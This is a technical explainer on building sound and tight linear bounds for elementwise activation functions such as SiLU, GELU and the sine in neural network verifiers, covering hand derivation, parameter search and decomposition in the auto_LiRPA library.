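# Automated synthesis of sound linear bounds for elementwise functions

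## What a linear bound on an activation function must do

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The usual case is robustness, where the goal is to prove that a correctly classified image keeps its classification however its pixels change, as long as each changes by at most some small amount ε. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier.

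Calculating exactly how large a perturbation a neural network can withstand can take a long time. A network alternates between linear layers, which multiply numbers by weights and add them up, and activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. Without the activation functions, the whole network would be a single linear map. ReLU, max(x, 0), was for years the most common activation function, and even for ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that one exact solver can take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. The paper's own method, CROWN, instead encloses each activation function between two straight lines. It handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, but the perturbation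 it certifies can be smaller than the one the network actually withstands.

Scalable verifiers still work this way. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) builds on this approach to verify neural networks that control physical systems, and notes that the bounds are exact at the linear layers and inexact at the nonlinear ones. Any precision a verifier loses in one pass through the network therefore comes from its linear bounds on the activation functions.

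### Soundness

An activation function is normally an elementwise function, meaning that it acts on each neuron's value separately, so the problem has one dimension. For each neuron the verifier has an input interval [l, u], the range of values that the neuron's input can take for the network inputs under study. It needs four numbers a_l, b_l, a_u and b_u such that

for all x in [l, u]: a_l·x + b_l ≤ f(x) ≤ a_u·x + b_u.

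Lines that satisfy this condition are sound. The condition is demanding because it must hold for all x. Comparing the line with the function at a thousand points does not prove that the bound holds between them, and a line is unsound if the function crosses it by any amount.

One example runs through everything that follows: SiLU(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), on the interval [−2, 2]. Much of the literature calls the same function Swish. Its graph resembles a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip left of zero, lowest near x = −1.28, where the value is about −0.278. Two parallel lines enclose it:

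0.5x ≤ SiLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.7616.

SiLU(x) − 0.5x equals (x/2)·tanh(x/2), which is never negative because both factors have the same sign. The product grows with distance from zero, so on [−2, 2] it peaks at the two ends, where it equals tanh(1) = 0.76159... The upper line remains sound if this value is rounded up to 0.7616, but not if it is rounded down to 0.761.

A ReLU neuron whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero needs no approximation, because the function is a straight line there (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026). SiLU has no straight stretch, so any linear bound on it loses some precision on every interval of positive width.

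### Bound propagation

Bound propagation combines the linear bounds of all layers into a bound on the network's output. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron receives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the second receives z₂ = x₁ − x₂, a layer that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, use in an example with a different activation function. Both neurons then have the input interval [−2, 2]. Let the output be

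y = SiLU(z₁) − SiLU(z₂) + 2,

and read it as the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The verifier has to prove that y > 0 for all permitted inputs, so it looks for a lower bound on y.

It replaces each SiLU by a line, and the sign of the coefficient decides which. SiLU(z₁) has the coefficient +1, so a lower bound on y needs a lower bound on SiLU(z₁), which is 0.5z₁. SiLU(z₂) has the coefficient −1. Here y is smallest when SiLU(z₂) is largest, and the verifier substitutes the upper line:

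y ≥ 0.5z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 0.7616) + 2 = 0.5(z₁ − z₂) + 1.2384 = x₂ + 1.2384.

The x₁ terms cancel. Since x₂ is at least −1, y is at least 0.2384, so the property holds. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound on y.

The result happens to be exact in this small case, since the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gives y = SiLU(0) − SiLU(2) + 2 = 0.2384. It is rarely exact for larger networks.

Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers, fails on the same network. SiLU's values on [−2, 2] run from about −0.2785 to 1.7616, so interval arithmetic proves only that y ≥ −0.2785 − 1.7616 + 2 = −0.04. This bound combines z₁ = −1.28 with z₂ = 2, a pair that no permitted input produces. Lines preserve the dependence on x₁ and x₂, which ranges discard. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) notes that plain interval bounds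 extend easily to any network but can be very loose.

The example also shows that a loose line can prevent a proof and an unsound line can produce a false one. If the upper line has intercept c instead of 0.7616, the lower bound on y becomes 1 − c. With c = 1.1, the line is sound but too loose for the verifier to prove robustness, although the network is robust. With c = 0.5, the line is unsound, and the verifier reports y ≥ 0.5 even though a permitted input gives y = 0.2384. If the constant 2 in the network is then changed to 1.6, the verifier with the unsound line still reports a positive margin of 0.1, but the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gives y = −0.16 and is misclassified. Nothing in the verifier's output indicates that the proof is false.

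In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) write the sign rule for a whole layer with matrices. Let A hold the coefficients of the layer's outputs, with positive entries A₊ and negative entries A₋. For a lower bound, the new coefficients are A₊a_l + A₋a_u, and A₊b_l + A₋b_u is added to the constant. The verifier repeats this step from the output back to the input, so the procedure is also called back-substitution. The result is one linear function A₀x + c of the network's input. If each input coordinate may differ by up to ε from a point x₀, the function's minimum is A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c, where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, A₀ = (0, 1), x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and c = 1.2384, so the minimum is again 0.2384.

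In a deeper network, the verifier must first find [l, u] for each hidden neuron by running the same procedure on the layers before that neuron, once for the upper bound and once for the lower. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Errors also compound, because a loose line in an early layer widens the input intervals of later neurons, and wider intervals force looser lines.

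Several short segments on each side would follow a curve more closely than one line, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that the number of constraints then grows exponentially from layer to layer. Kern and colleagues explain that with exactly one line above and one below, the verifier can use back-substitution instead of a general solver for linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints), and that under mild conditions it gets the same bounds much faster.

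### Tightness

Infinitely many pairs of lines are sound for SiLU on [−2, 2], and a verifier has to pick one. The ideal pair would give the best bound on the network's output, but it depends on all the other neurons at once, and Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, call it impractical to compute. The common practice is to judge each neuron alone and call a line tight if it leaves little area between itself and the function over the input interval. However, Kern and colleagues warn that the pair with the least area may not give the best output bound.

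As a measure it has one great convenience. For any line ax + b, with m = (l + u)/2 as the midpoint of the interval,

∫ₗᵘ (ax + b) dx = a(u² − l²)/2 + b(u − l) = (u − l)·(a·m + b).

The area under a line, counted as negative where the line is below zero, is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. The area between an upper line and the function f is this area minus the integral of f, which is the same for every line. So the best upper line is the sound one that is lowest at the midpoint, and the best lower line is the sound one that is highest there. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove this identity in *SOL* for functions of any number of variables, with the region's centre of mass in place of the midpoint.

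For a convex function, one whose graph curves upward throughout the interval, the identity settles both lines at once. A sound upper line is at least f(l) high at the left end and f(u) at the right end, so at the midpoint it is at least as high as their average. The chord, the line through the two endpoint values, has exactly that height, and a convex function never rises above its chord. A sound lower line can be no higher than f(m) at the midpoint. The tangent line there, which touches the function and has the same slope, reaches f(m), and a convex function never falls below its tangents. The area between the two best lines is then

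(u − l)·[(f(l) + f(u))/2 − f(m)].

SiLU is convex on [−2, 2]. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives a second derivative for it that rearranges to sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x))·(2 − x·tanh(x/2)), which is positive when x is within about 2.4 of zero. The endpoint values are −0.2384 and 1.7616, so the chord is 0.5x + 0.7616. At the midpoint SiLU is 0 and its slope is 0.5, so the tangent line is 0.5x. The lines from the beginning of this example are therefore the best possible ones. The area between them is 4 × 0.7616, or about 3.05, of which about 1.92 lies above the curve and 1.12 below it. On this interval, any pair of lines with a smaller area between them is unsound, and any pair with a larger area is looser than necessary.

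The recipe fails on wider intervals. On [−6, 0], the tangent at the midpoint is not a lower bound, because at x = −6 it equals 0.12 while SiLU is −0.015. Such intervals matter in practice, since Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found in *Searching for Activation Functions* that a large share of the inputs to SiLU in a trained network fell between −5 and 0. For functions that bend both ways, Biktairov and Deshmukh generalise the midpoint rule using the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the graph.

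### Where new functions come from

New activation functions keep appearing, mainly because small changes in the activation function sometimes make networks more accurate, so it isn't enough to work out the lines once for ReLU and SiLU. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) multiplied x by the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, this GELU had a median error of 7.89%, against 8.16% for ReLU. They also tried x·sigmoid(x), which they named SiLU, and found it worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

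A year later, Ramachandran and colleagues automated the search. Their program built candidates from a list of elementary functions and operations, trained a small image classifier with each one, and kept those that scored best. The larger search spaces held around 10¹² possibilities. The best function it found was x·sigmoid(βx), which is SiLU when β = 1. The search also found cos(x) − x and arctan(x)² − x. Nine years later, Kern and colleagues tested their verification method on the second of these, among other functions.

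People also kept inventing activation functions by hand. *Mish* (2019), inspired by Swish, proposed x·tanh(softplus(x)), where softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x). Mish looks much like SiLU on a plot, but it lacks the symmetry that made the soundness proof above short. *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) used the sine in networks that store an image or a video as a function of position. These networks can also represent the derivatives of the picture, since the derivative of a sine is a shifted sine. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) counted 400 activation functions.

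The most recent searches do not even have a fixed list of building blocks. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, let language models write candidates as Python programs, starting from ReLU. In a typical run the search rediscovered SiLU early on and then moved to new combinations such as GELUSine, which is GELU(x) + 0.1·sin(x). On synthetic data from outside the training range, GELUSine had a test loss of 0.055, against 0.079 for GELU and 0.093 for ReLU. The inputs to the function in those trained networks ranged over roughly [−2, 2], wide enough for the added wave to matter. (Some of the other finds compute statistics over a whole batch of inputs. They are not elementwise, and a pair of lines over one neuron's interval cannot describe them.)

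Some of these functions are already widely used. Kern and colleagues list GELU in GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers, and Swish and its variants in LLaMA and the YOLO object detectors. Ramachandran and colleagues describe replacing ReLU with Swish as a one-line code change, but verifying the new network requires new linear bounds for every interval [l, u] that can occur, and a proof that those bounds are sound.

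Approaches differ in whether a person or a program supplies the lines and proves them sound. An expert can do both by hand, one function at a time. Experts can also derive and prove bounds only for elementary operations, such as multiplication and the exponential, and let a program compose the results. Alternatively, a program can fit lines to samples of the function, and then a solver, or an argument based on how fast the function can change, establishes soundness for the interval at hand. The remaining option is to find a bound rule, a function that takes any interval [l, u] and returns the coefficients of the two lines, and to prove it for all intervals before verification starts. When the proof happens matters a lot in practice, because a network with 10,000 hidden neurons can require bounds on 10,000 different intervals for a single image.

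## Deriving the bounds by hand for each function

Hand derivation starts from a function's curvature. Where a function is convex, its chord bounds it from above and its tangents bound it from below, and these roles reverse where it is concave. *GEAR* (2026), a GPU solver for nonlinear optimisation problems, bounds the logarithm, the square root, 1/x and the exponential in this way. The only choice left is where the tangent touches the function, and GEAR uses the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord. An expert can solve for that point on paper. For the square root on [l, u], the chord has slope 1/(√l + √u) and the tangent at t has slope 1/(2√t), so t = ((√l + √u)/2)². For SiLU on [−2, 2], the parallel tangent touches at 0, which gives the line 0.5x again.

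Once such a formula has been derived, few methods are faster. Computing a pair of lines takes a few arithmetic operations, which are the same for every neuron, so a GPU can process a whole layer at once. The proof covers all intervals, so the verifier doesn't need to check the bounds as it runs.

α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, relies largely on bounds derived by hand. It is based on α-CROWN, which goes back to *Fast and Complete* (2020) and has hand-written bounds for many functions. Kern and colleagues compared α-CROWN with their own automatic method on a GELU network that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 images, α-CROWN took 6.7 seconds with its initial bounding lines, and the automatic method took 647 seconds.

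### The bounds for GELU

GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its second derivative is φ(x)·(2 − x²), where φ is the normal density, so GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave on either side. α,β-CROWN had no tunable bounds for GELU until Shi and colleagues derived them for GenBaB, their branch-and-bound extension of the verifier. On intervals on one side of zero, which contain at most one inflection point (a point where the curvature changes sign), they treat GELU like a sigmoid. Their new derivation is for intervals with l < 0 < u.

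On these intervals the upper line is the chord. Shi and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short. Let m be the chord's slope. GELU(l) is negative and GELU(u) is positive, so m > 0. Since Φ < 1, GELU(u) < u and GELU(l) > l. GELU therefore rises by less than u − l over the interval, so m < 1.

GELU's own slope lies outside that range at both extremes. To the right of √2, the function is concave and its slope decreases towards 1, so the slope stays above 1. To the left of −√2, the slope is negative because it decreases from 0 at minus infinity.

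Let d(x) be GELU(x) minus the chord, which is 0 at both l and u. If u is above √2, then d rises from √2 to u and ends at 0, so it is never positive there. If l is below −√2, then d starts at 0 and falls until −√2, so it is never positive there either. On the part in between, d is convex and at most 0 at both ends, and a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values. So GELU never rises above the chord. The same argument works for SiLU, which is convex within about 2.4 of zero and whose slope approaches 0 and 1 in the same way.

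For the lower line there is a choice of tangents. A binary search finds the touching point p whose tangent passes exactly through the left end of the graph, by solving

GELU′(p)·(p − l) + GELU(l) = GELU(p).

A second search finds the point q whose tangent passes through the right end. Every tangent that touches the curve between p and q is a sound lower line. On [−3, 3], for example, p is about −0.976, q is about 0.976, and the chord is 0.5x + 1.496.

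These tangents are sound lower bounds. Each one touches the curve in its convex part, so it stays at or below the curve there. At l, it is no higher than GELU(l). Between l and −√2, the curve is concave and lies on or above the chord between its endpoints. The tangent is at or below the curve at both endpoints, so it stays at or below the chord, and therefore the curve, in between. The same reasoning applies on the right.

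Any error in the touching point that the search returns must be to the right. A touching point of −0.98 is only 0.004 too far to the left, but its tangent has the value −0.0020 at x = −3, where GELU is −0.0040. The line is therefore above the function there and is not a sound lower bound.

### Tangent points that the verifier can tune

Shi and colleagues call such bounds "optimizable" because the verifier can adjust the touching point, and every allowed point gives a sound line. ReLU is the simplest example. When l < 0 < u, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) allows any lower line ax with a slope a between 0 and 1. All of these lines are sound because ax is at most 0 for negative x and at most x for positive x.

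Tuning helps because the best line depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the output is y = SiLU(z) + 0.5, with z between −2 and 2. The minimum of SiLU is about −0.279, so y is always at least 0.221. The midpoint tangent 0.5z leaves the least area between itself and the curve, but it drops to −1 at z = −2, so the verifier can prove only that y ≥ −0.5. Gradient descent would improve this bound by moving the tangent point left. The lower bound on y is −0.079 with the tangent at −0.5 and 0.159 with the tangent at −1. At −1.278 the tangent is horizontal and the bound is exact, although this line leaves about twice as much area as the midpoint tangent. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive, because every line tried along the way is sound.

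In a full network, the verifier computes how the output bound changes with each touching point and adjusts all the points together. Changing the lines also changes the input intervals of later neurons, so the verifier has to update the range of allowed touching points, but it never has to prove a line sound again. Kern and colleagues point out that methods which fit a line and then check it would need a new check for each slope they try, so this tuning would require too much computation to be practical.

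On one GELU network, tuning alone verified 44 of 100 images on which CROWN with fixed lines had failed. Tuning also makes up for a poor starting line. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) worked out a finer case distinction for GELU because they needed guaranteed ranges for networks that compute on encrypted data. Their lines gave significantly tighter bounds than those of Shi and colleagues before tuning, but almost the same bounds afterwards. An expert can therefore use a rather crude rule, provided it leaves the right parameter free to tune.

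### How the cases multiply

A function with k inflection points has k + 1 regions of constant curvature. The interval can start in any region and end in the same one or any later one, which gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 cases. The sigmoid has three and GELU has six. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) bounds 2·sech(x), a bell-shaped curve that also has six cases, for networks trained to satisfy differential equations. The paper does not repeat the case analysis for this curve because it has already analysed the derivative of tanh, which has the same shape.

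The sine has infinitely many inflection points, and the analysis stays finite only because they recur regularly. Shi and colleagues first try the chord as a bound and keep it if it is sound. If it is not, and the sine is monotonic on the interval with at most one inflection point, as on [−1.5, 1.5], they treat it like a sigmoid. The remaining intervals contain several peaks and troughs.

On such an interval, the lower line can be a tangent that touches the curve slightly to the left of the first trough after l. This tangent slopes downwards, so it passes below all later troughs and can fail only by crossing the curve near l. The program shifts l by a multiple of 2π into a standard cycle, uses binary search to find the tangent that passes through the left end of the graph, and shifts the result back. Any touching point from there to the bottom of the trough gives a valid lower line. A mirror-image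 search covers upward-sloping tangents at the last trough before u.

The two families meet in the horizontal line y = −1, which touches both troughs. A single parameter can therefore describe all the allowed lines, with the touching point jumping from the first trough to the last as the slope passes through zero. The allowed range of touching points can be narrow. On [0, 10], which contains a single trough, the touching point must lie between roughly 4.494 and 4.799. The construction for the upper line is the same, with peaks in place of troughs.

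These derivations do not carry over to a slightly different function. GELUSine, for example, adds 0.1·sin(x) to GELU. The proof for GELU's chord relied on the slope staying above 1 far to the right, but GELUSine's slope there oscillates between 0.9 and 1.1. On some intervals, the chord is not a sound upper bound for GELUSine. On [−0.1, 9.4], the chord is 8.01 at x = 8, below GELUSine's value of 8.10.

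### Automated search within a hand-made family

In a partly automated approach, an expert fixes a family of sound lines and a program chooses among them. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* for the sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped functions, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right.

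If the interval contains zero, the upper line is a tangent at some point t ≥ 0. It is never below the curve on the concave side, which includes 0. On the convex side, the curve stays under its chord, so the line is sound there if it is not below the function at l and at 0. The tangent is therefore sound exactly when it is not below the function at l. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses such facts in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For S-shaped functions, its checker compares values at only four points to determine whether a pair of lines is sound on the whole interval.

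CROWN finds the touching point t by binary search. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the smallest sound t is about 0.92. König and colleagues use a cruder search, which starts at a point s and repeatedly multiplies it by a fixed multiplier until the line is sound. With s = 0.5 and a multiplier of 1.5, the touching point moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and then stops at 1.125. With a multiplier of 2, it stops at 1. All neurons share the same s and multiplier, so the program has to search only a two-dimensional space for their values, however large the network is.

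SMAC, a general-purpose configuration tool, performs this search. It picks s from [0.01, 2] and the multiplier from [1.01, 3], with the signs reversed for lower lines. It then runs the verifier to obtain a lower bound on the network's output, and uses a statistical model fitted to the results so far to choose the next pair. SMAC runs 150 trials for each image.

König and colleagues tested this on four networks with four perturbation sizes each, using 100 images per setting. The baseline was CROWN with its default settings, which include tuning for sigmoid networks but not for tanh. They report that the average lower bound improved by 25%. Much of that figure comes from one setting, a convolutional sigmoid network with ε = 0.0313, where the average bound rose from −15.611 to −5.506. They count this as a 184% improvement because they divide by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives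 65% for this setting and about 15% on average over all sixteen.

Few of these gains led to new proofs. Across all settings, the number of certified images rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. Most average bounds were still far below zero after the search, and raising a bound from −18.4 to −16.4 proves nothing new. The extra proofs came from images whose bounds were already close to zero. Eight more images is a small improvement for 150 verifier runs per image, although König and colleagues suggest that a search with more than two parameters might do better.

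### Dependence on experts

König and colleagues automate the choice of a line, but an expert still has to supply the family and prove it sound. The main objection to hand derivation is that someone must repeat this work for every new function, which can include the derivative of a familiar one. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), for example, deals with networks that certify that a controlled system stays within a safe region, and needs bounds on both tanh and its derivative. The derivative has inflection points at about ±0.66 and requires a separate derivation. Kern and colleagues counted 1,340 lines of code for α-CROWN's bounds on a set of one-variable functions, compared with 154 for the same set in their own system.

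Bounds derived by experts can also be loose. Kern and colleagues show an interval on which α-CROWN's initial lines for tanh enclose an area of 7.48, when an area of 4.54 would be enough. On the GELU network mentioned earlier, the hand-derived lines certified 64 images before tuning and 70 after, while the automatic method certified 72 and 75. Tuning reduced the gap from eight images to five, but the automatic method still certified more, even though specialists had studied GELU closely.

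Mistakes are the more serious worry because an unsound line can go unnoticed. In their sine derivation, Kern and colleagues state that −sin(x) is positive between 0 and π, where it is negative, although their conclusion is correct. König and colleagues describe a validity check that compares the line with the function at the touching point. Taken literally, this check would accept every tangent, because a tangent equals the function where it touches. The check needs to compare them at l instead. Neither slip shows that the software is wrong, but a programmer working only from the text could introduce an error, and wrong results from verifiers do get published.

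The objection matters more for some functions than for others. Many networks share the sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU, so one derivation serves thousands of verification runs and the expert's effort hardly matters. But if a function was newly produced by a search program and only one network uses it, deriving its bounds may take longer than training the network did. α-CROWN has no hand-written rule for such functions, so it breaks them down into elementary operations that it can already bound.

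## Building bounds from elementary operations

Many functions without a hand-derived rule are combinations of functions that have one. SiLU is x times the sigmoid, and GELUSine is GELU plus a tenth of the sine. The auto_LiRPA library, which computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN, can decompose such a function into elementary operations, bound each one separately, and compose the results. A new function needs no separate analysis if its formula uses only operations the library already covers.

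### A network as a graph of operations

When Xu and colleagues wrote the library, researchers were extending linear bounds to residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers with separate derivations and code for each. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program each network's gradients by hand. Their library takes a model written in PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks, and represents it as a graph. Some nodes hold the inputs and weights. Each of the others performs one operation on the values of the nodes that feed into it.

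Each type of operation has a bounding function. During back-substitution, it takes a node's coefficient in the current bound and returns coefficients for the node's inputs, plus a constant. This step is exact for affine operations, such as dense and convolutional layers. A nonlinear function of one input, such as the sigmoid, needs two lines and the sign rule. A function of two inputs, such as multiplication or division, needs two planes of the form αx + βy + γ and the same sign rule.

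For SiLU, the graph consists of the input x and the nodes s = sigmoid(x) and p = x·s. To bound p from above, the library starts with the coefficient 1 on p, replaces p by a plane in x and s, and then replaces s by a line in x. Both replacements contribute a coefficient on x, and the library adds them. It processes each node only after all the nodes that depend on it, so the sum includes every contribution.

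Xu and colleagues prove that the final bound is sound if every bounding function is sound. The derivation starts from p ≤ p, which is true, and each step replaces a term with one at least as large. The method doesn't require running a solver on the composite function or knowing where that function is convex.

Decomposition requires more input intervals, because the verifier now needs a range for sigmoid(x) as well as for x. To save time, the library can compute these ranges by interval arithmetic instead of back-substitution.

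### SiLU in two steps

On [−2, 2], the best upper line for the sigmoid passes through the left end of the graph and touches the curve near x = 0.92. The best lower line is its mirror image. With the intercepts rounded outward, this gives

0.204x + 0.4726 ≤ sigmoid(x) ≤ 0.204x + 0.5274.

(Rounding the intercepts to 0.473 and 0.527 would make both lines slightly unsound.)

The next step is the product x·s, where x lies between −2 and 2 and s between 0.1192 and 0.8808. Both x + 2 and s − 0.1192 are at least zero, so their product is too, and multiplying it out gives

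x·s ≥ 0.1192x − 2s + 0.2384.

The other combinations of range ends give one more lower plane and two upper planes. The library replaces s with the sigmoid's upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient of s.

| Plane for x·s | Line for SiLU(x) |
|---|---|
| lower: 0.1192x − 2s + 0.2384 | −0.2888x − 0.8164 |
| lower: 0.8808x + 2s − 1.7616 | 1.2888x − 0.8164 |
| upper: 0.8808x − 2s + 1.7616 | 0.4728x + 0.8164 |
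| upper: 0.1192x + 2s − 0.2384 | 0.5272x + 0.8164 |

All four lines are sound. At the midpoint, the lower lines are at −0.8164 and the upper lines are at 0.8164, so any pair of one lower and one upper line encloses an area of 4 × 1.6328, or about 6.53. The best possible pair encloses 3.05.

Shi and colleagues made the product bound tunable by letting the verifier mix the two lower planes in any proportion, and likewise the two upper planes. A mixture of sound planes is still sound. In this example, equal shares are best for the area, because the s terms cancel and the sigmoid's approximation error disappears with them. The result is

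0.5x − 0.7616 ≤ SiLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.7616.

The upper line is now the chord, which is the best possible. The lower line is still 0.7616 below the best one, and the area is 6.09, twice the minimum.

That is enough to make a proof fail. For the small network with output y = SiLU(z₁) − SiLU(z₂) + 2, the best lines prove that y is at least 0.2384. With the mixed lines, the verifier gets only y ≥ x₂ + 0.4768, which can be as low as −0.5232. Interval arithmetic with SiLU's exact range gives a better bound on this network, −0.04.

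### Where the area is lost

No other mixture can raise the lower line at the midpoint, because a plane for x·s must hold for every x and s in their ranges, including pairs that cannot occur together. One such pair is x = −2 and s = 0.8808, with product −1.7616, although the sigmoid of −2 is actually 0.1192. Another is x = 2 and s = 0.1192, with product 0.2384. A plane that stays below the product at both points can be no higher than −0.7616 halfway between them, at x = 0 and s = 0.5, where the true value, SiLU(0), is 0.

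Paulsen and Wang explain the looseness by the error in the sigmoid's lines, which partly hides the fact that both factors depend on x. For SiLU on [−2, 2], that error plays only a small part. Even if the sigmoid's bounds were exact, the argument above would still hold the lower line down to −0.7616. But a product step that used the sigmoid's lines, and not just its range, would lose very little. To see this, write s = 0.204x + 0.5 + e, where the error e is at most 0.0274 in size. Then

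x·s = 0.204x² + 0.5x + e·x ≥ 0.5x − 0.0548,

because x² is never negative and x is at most 2 in size.

Linear bounds account for a variable shared between the terms of a sum, as the cancelling x₁ terms in the small network showed, but the library's planes for products do not account for a variable shared between the factors. Squares therefore need a separate rule. If a program treats x² as a product of two unrelated factors, its lower line can be no higher than −4 at the midpoint, although x² is never negative.

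The loss can be larger on other intervals. Paulsen and Wang give the library's lines for SiLU on [−1.5, 5.5] as −0.15x − 0.495 and 0.825x + 0.96. These lines enclose an area of about 23.8, while the best pair encloses about 5.9. Nearly all of the difference lies below the curve, as it does on [−2, 2].

The result also depends on how the user writes the formula. If SiLU(x) is written as x/(1 + e^(−x)), the library has to bound an exponential and a reciprocal before the product. With a chord and a midpoint tangent at each step, the bounds on the sigmoid part at x = 0 are 0.21 and 0.79, compared with 0.4726 and 0.5274 for the dedicated sigmoid rule. The area for SiLU grows from 6.53 to 10.7 if the verifier uses the same product planes without mixing them.

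Bounds composed through a long chain of operations can be loose even if no variable occurs twice. The log-log function, 1 − e^(−e^x), is an S-shaped curve that Paulsen and Wang included in their tests. On [−2, 2], the inner exponential w = e^x runs from 0.14 to 7.39, and e^(−w) bends so sharply over that range that straight lines fit it badly. The composed lines enclose an area of at least 2.98, whichever tangents the verifier chooses, while the best pair of lines for the whole function encloses 0.55.

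GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, can split the range of a node that feeds several nonlinear operations, which tightens the bounds on all of them. If it splits x at 0, the sigmoid lies between 0.5 and 0.8808 on the right half, so SiLU lies between 0.5x and 0.8808x there. On the left half, SiLU lies between 0.5x and 0.1192x. The areas between the bounds on the two halves add up to 1.52, which is a quarter of the 6.09 before the split and half the area for the best single pair of linear bounds on the whole interval. However, the verifier then has two cases to check for this neuron, and the cases multiply if it has to split many neurons.

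### Functions that decompose well

The objection about impossible pairs does not apply when the factors are separate variables. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one element at a time, contains products such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), where x and y are the inputs of different neurons. When a verifier bounds one such product by itself, it must allow for every pair of values from the two input intervals. Both neurons depend on the same input sequence, but bounding the product as a whole over these intervals would not capture this dependence either. On an LSTM that classifies film reviews, decomposition certified slightly more inputs than LinSyn, Paulsen and Wang's own method, which bounds the product as a whole.

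Sums of functions with good rules of their own also decompose well. GELUSine is an example. On [−2, 2], GELU lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.9545, and 0.1·sin(x) lies between 0.0584x − 0.0259 and 0.0584x + 0.0259. Adding the lines gives

0.5584x − 0.0259 ≤ GELUSine(x) ≤ 0.5584x + 0.9804.

The area is about 4.03, 5% more than the minimum of 3.82, so an expert could spend days on the case analysis for GELUSine and barely tighten the bounds on this interval. The sum is also sound on every other interval where both rules are sound, including [−0.1, 9.4], where the chord is unsound.

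Loose linear bounds can also be much better than interval arithmetic. Xu and colleagues tested a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences and was trained without any attempt to make it robust. Transformers multiply matrices that both depend on the input, so techniques designed for simple layers don't cover them. When one word in each sentence could be replaced by a synonym, the library's linear bounds verified 65.0% of the test sentences, while interval arithmetic verified 0.6%.

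Decomposition is therefore a sensible default for a function that nobody has studied. It needs only arithmetic, and its soundness rests on a few rules that many users share. But the composed lines give no measure of how much tighter the best pair would be, so when a proof fails, the cause may be a fragile network or only that the function was written in a form that yields loose bounds.

### Supported operations and how to add one

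According to the change log in Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, the developers added tunable bounds for ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and max pooling in 2021, and for the sine, the cosine and GELU in 2023. The sine already had a fixed rule. The log mentions neither SiLU nor the arctangent, although it does not list every operation. The rules for the sigmoid and the product are enough to bound SiLU. The arctangent needs its own rule because it has no simple formula in terms of sigmoids and products, but the tangent construction for the sigmoid also works for it because it is S-shaped.

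If the library cannot bound an operation, it returns an error and no bounds. This is inconvenient but safe, because it cannot produce a false proof. Lightrun's *BatchNorm2d support* reproduces a 2020 bug report in which a user added batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values, and the program stopped while reading the network's graph. The developers added the operation within weeks. Paulsen and Wang could not run the library on an LSTM with hard tanh, which cuts x off at −1 and 1, because the library did not support the maximum of two variables.

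Sometimes the user can rewrite the function using elementary operations. For example, hard tanh equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. The resulting bounds are somewhat looser because the library bounds the two ReLUs separately. On [−2, 2], the composed bounds are 0.75x − 0.5 and 0.75x + 0.5, which enclose an area of 4, while the best pair of lines encloses 2.67.

The other option is to register a custom operation, as auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes. The user wraps the computation in a PyTorch function and gives the operation a name, so that it appears in the graph as a single node instead of several elementary ones. A PyTorch module then calls this function inside the network. The user also writes a class that computes the bounds and passes the library a dictionary that maps the operation's name to this class.

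auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* lists the methods that such a class can contain. One computes the ordinary value, another the output range for interval arithmetic, and two more the linear bounds for forward and backward propagation. The backward method receives the current coefficients and the input interval, and returns new coefficients and constants. For SiLU, a user could program the chord as the upper line and a tangent as the lower line, and the area on [−2, 2] would drop from 6.53 to 3.05.

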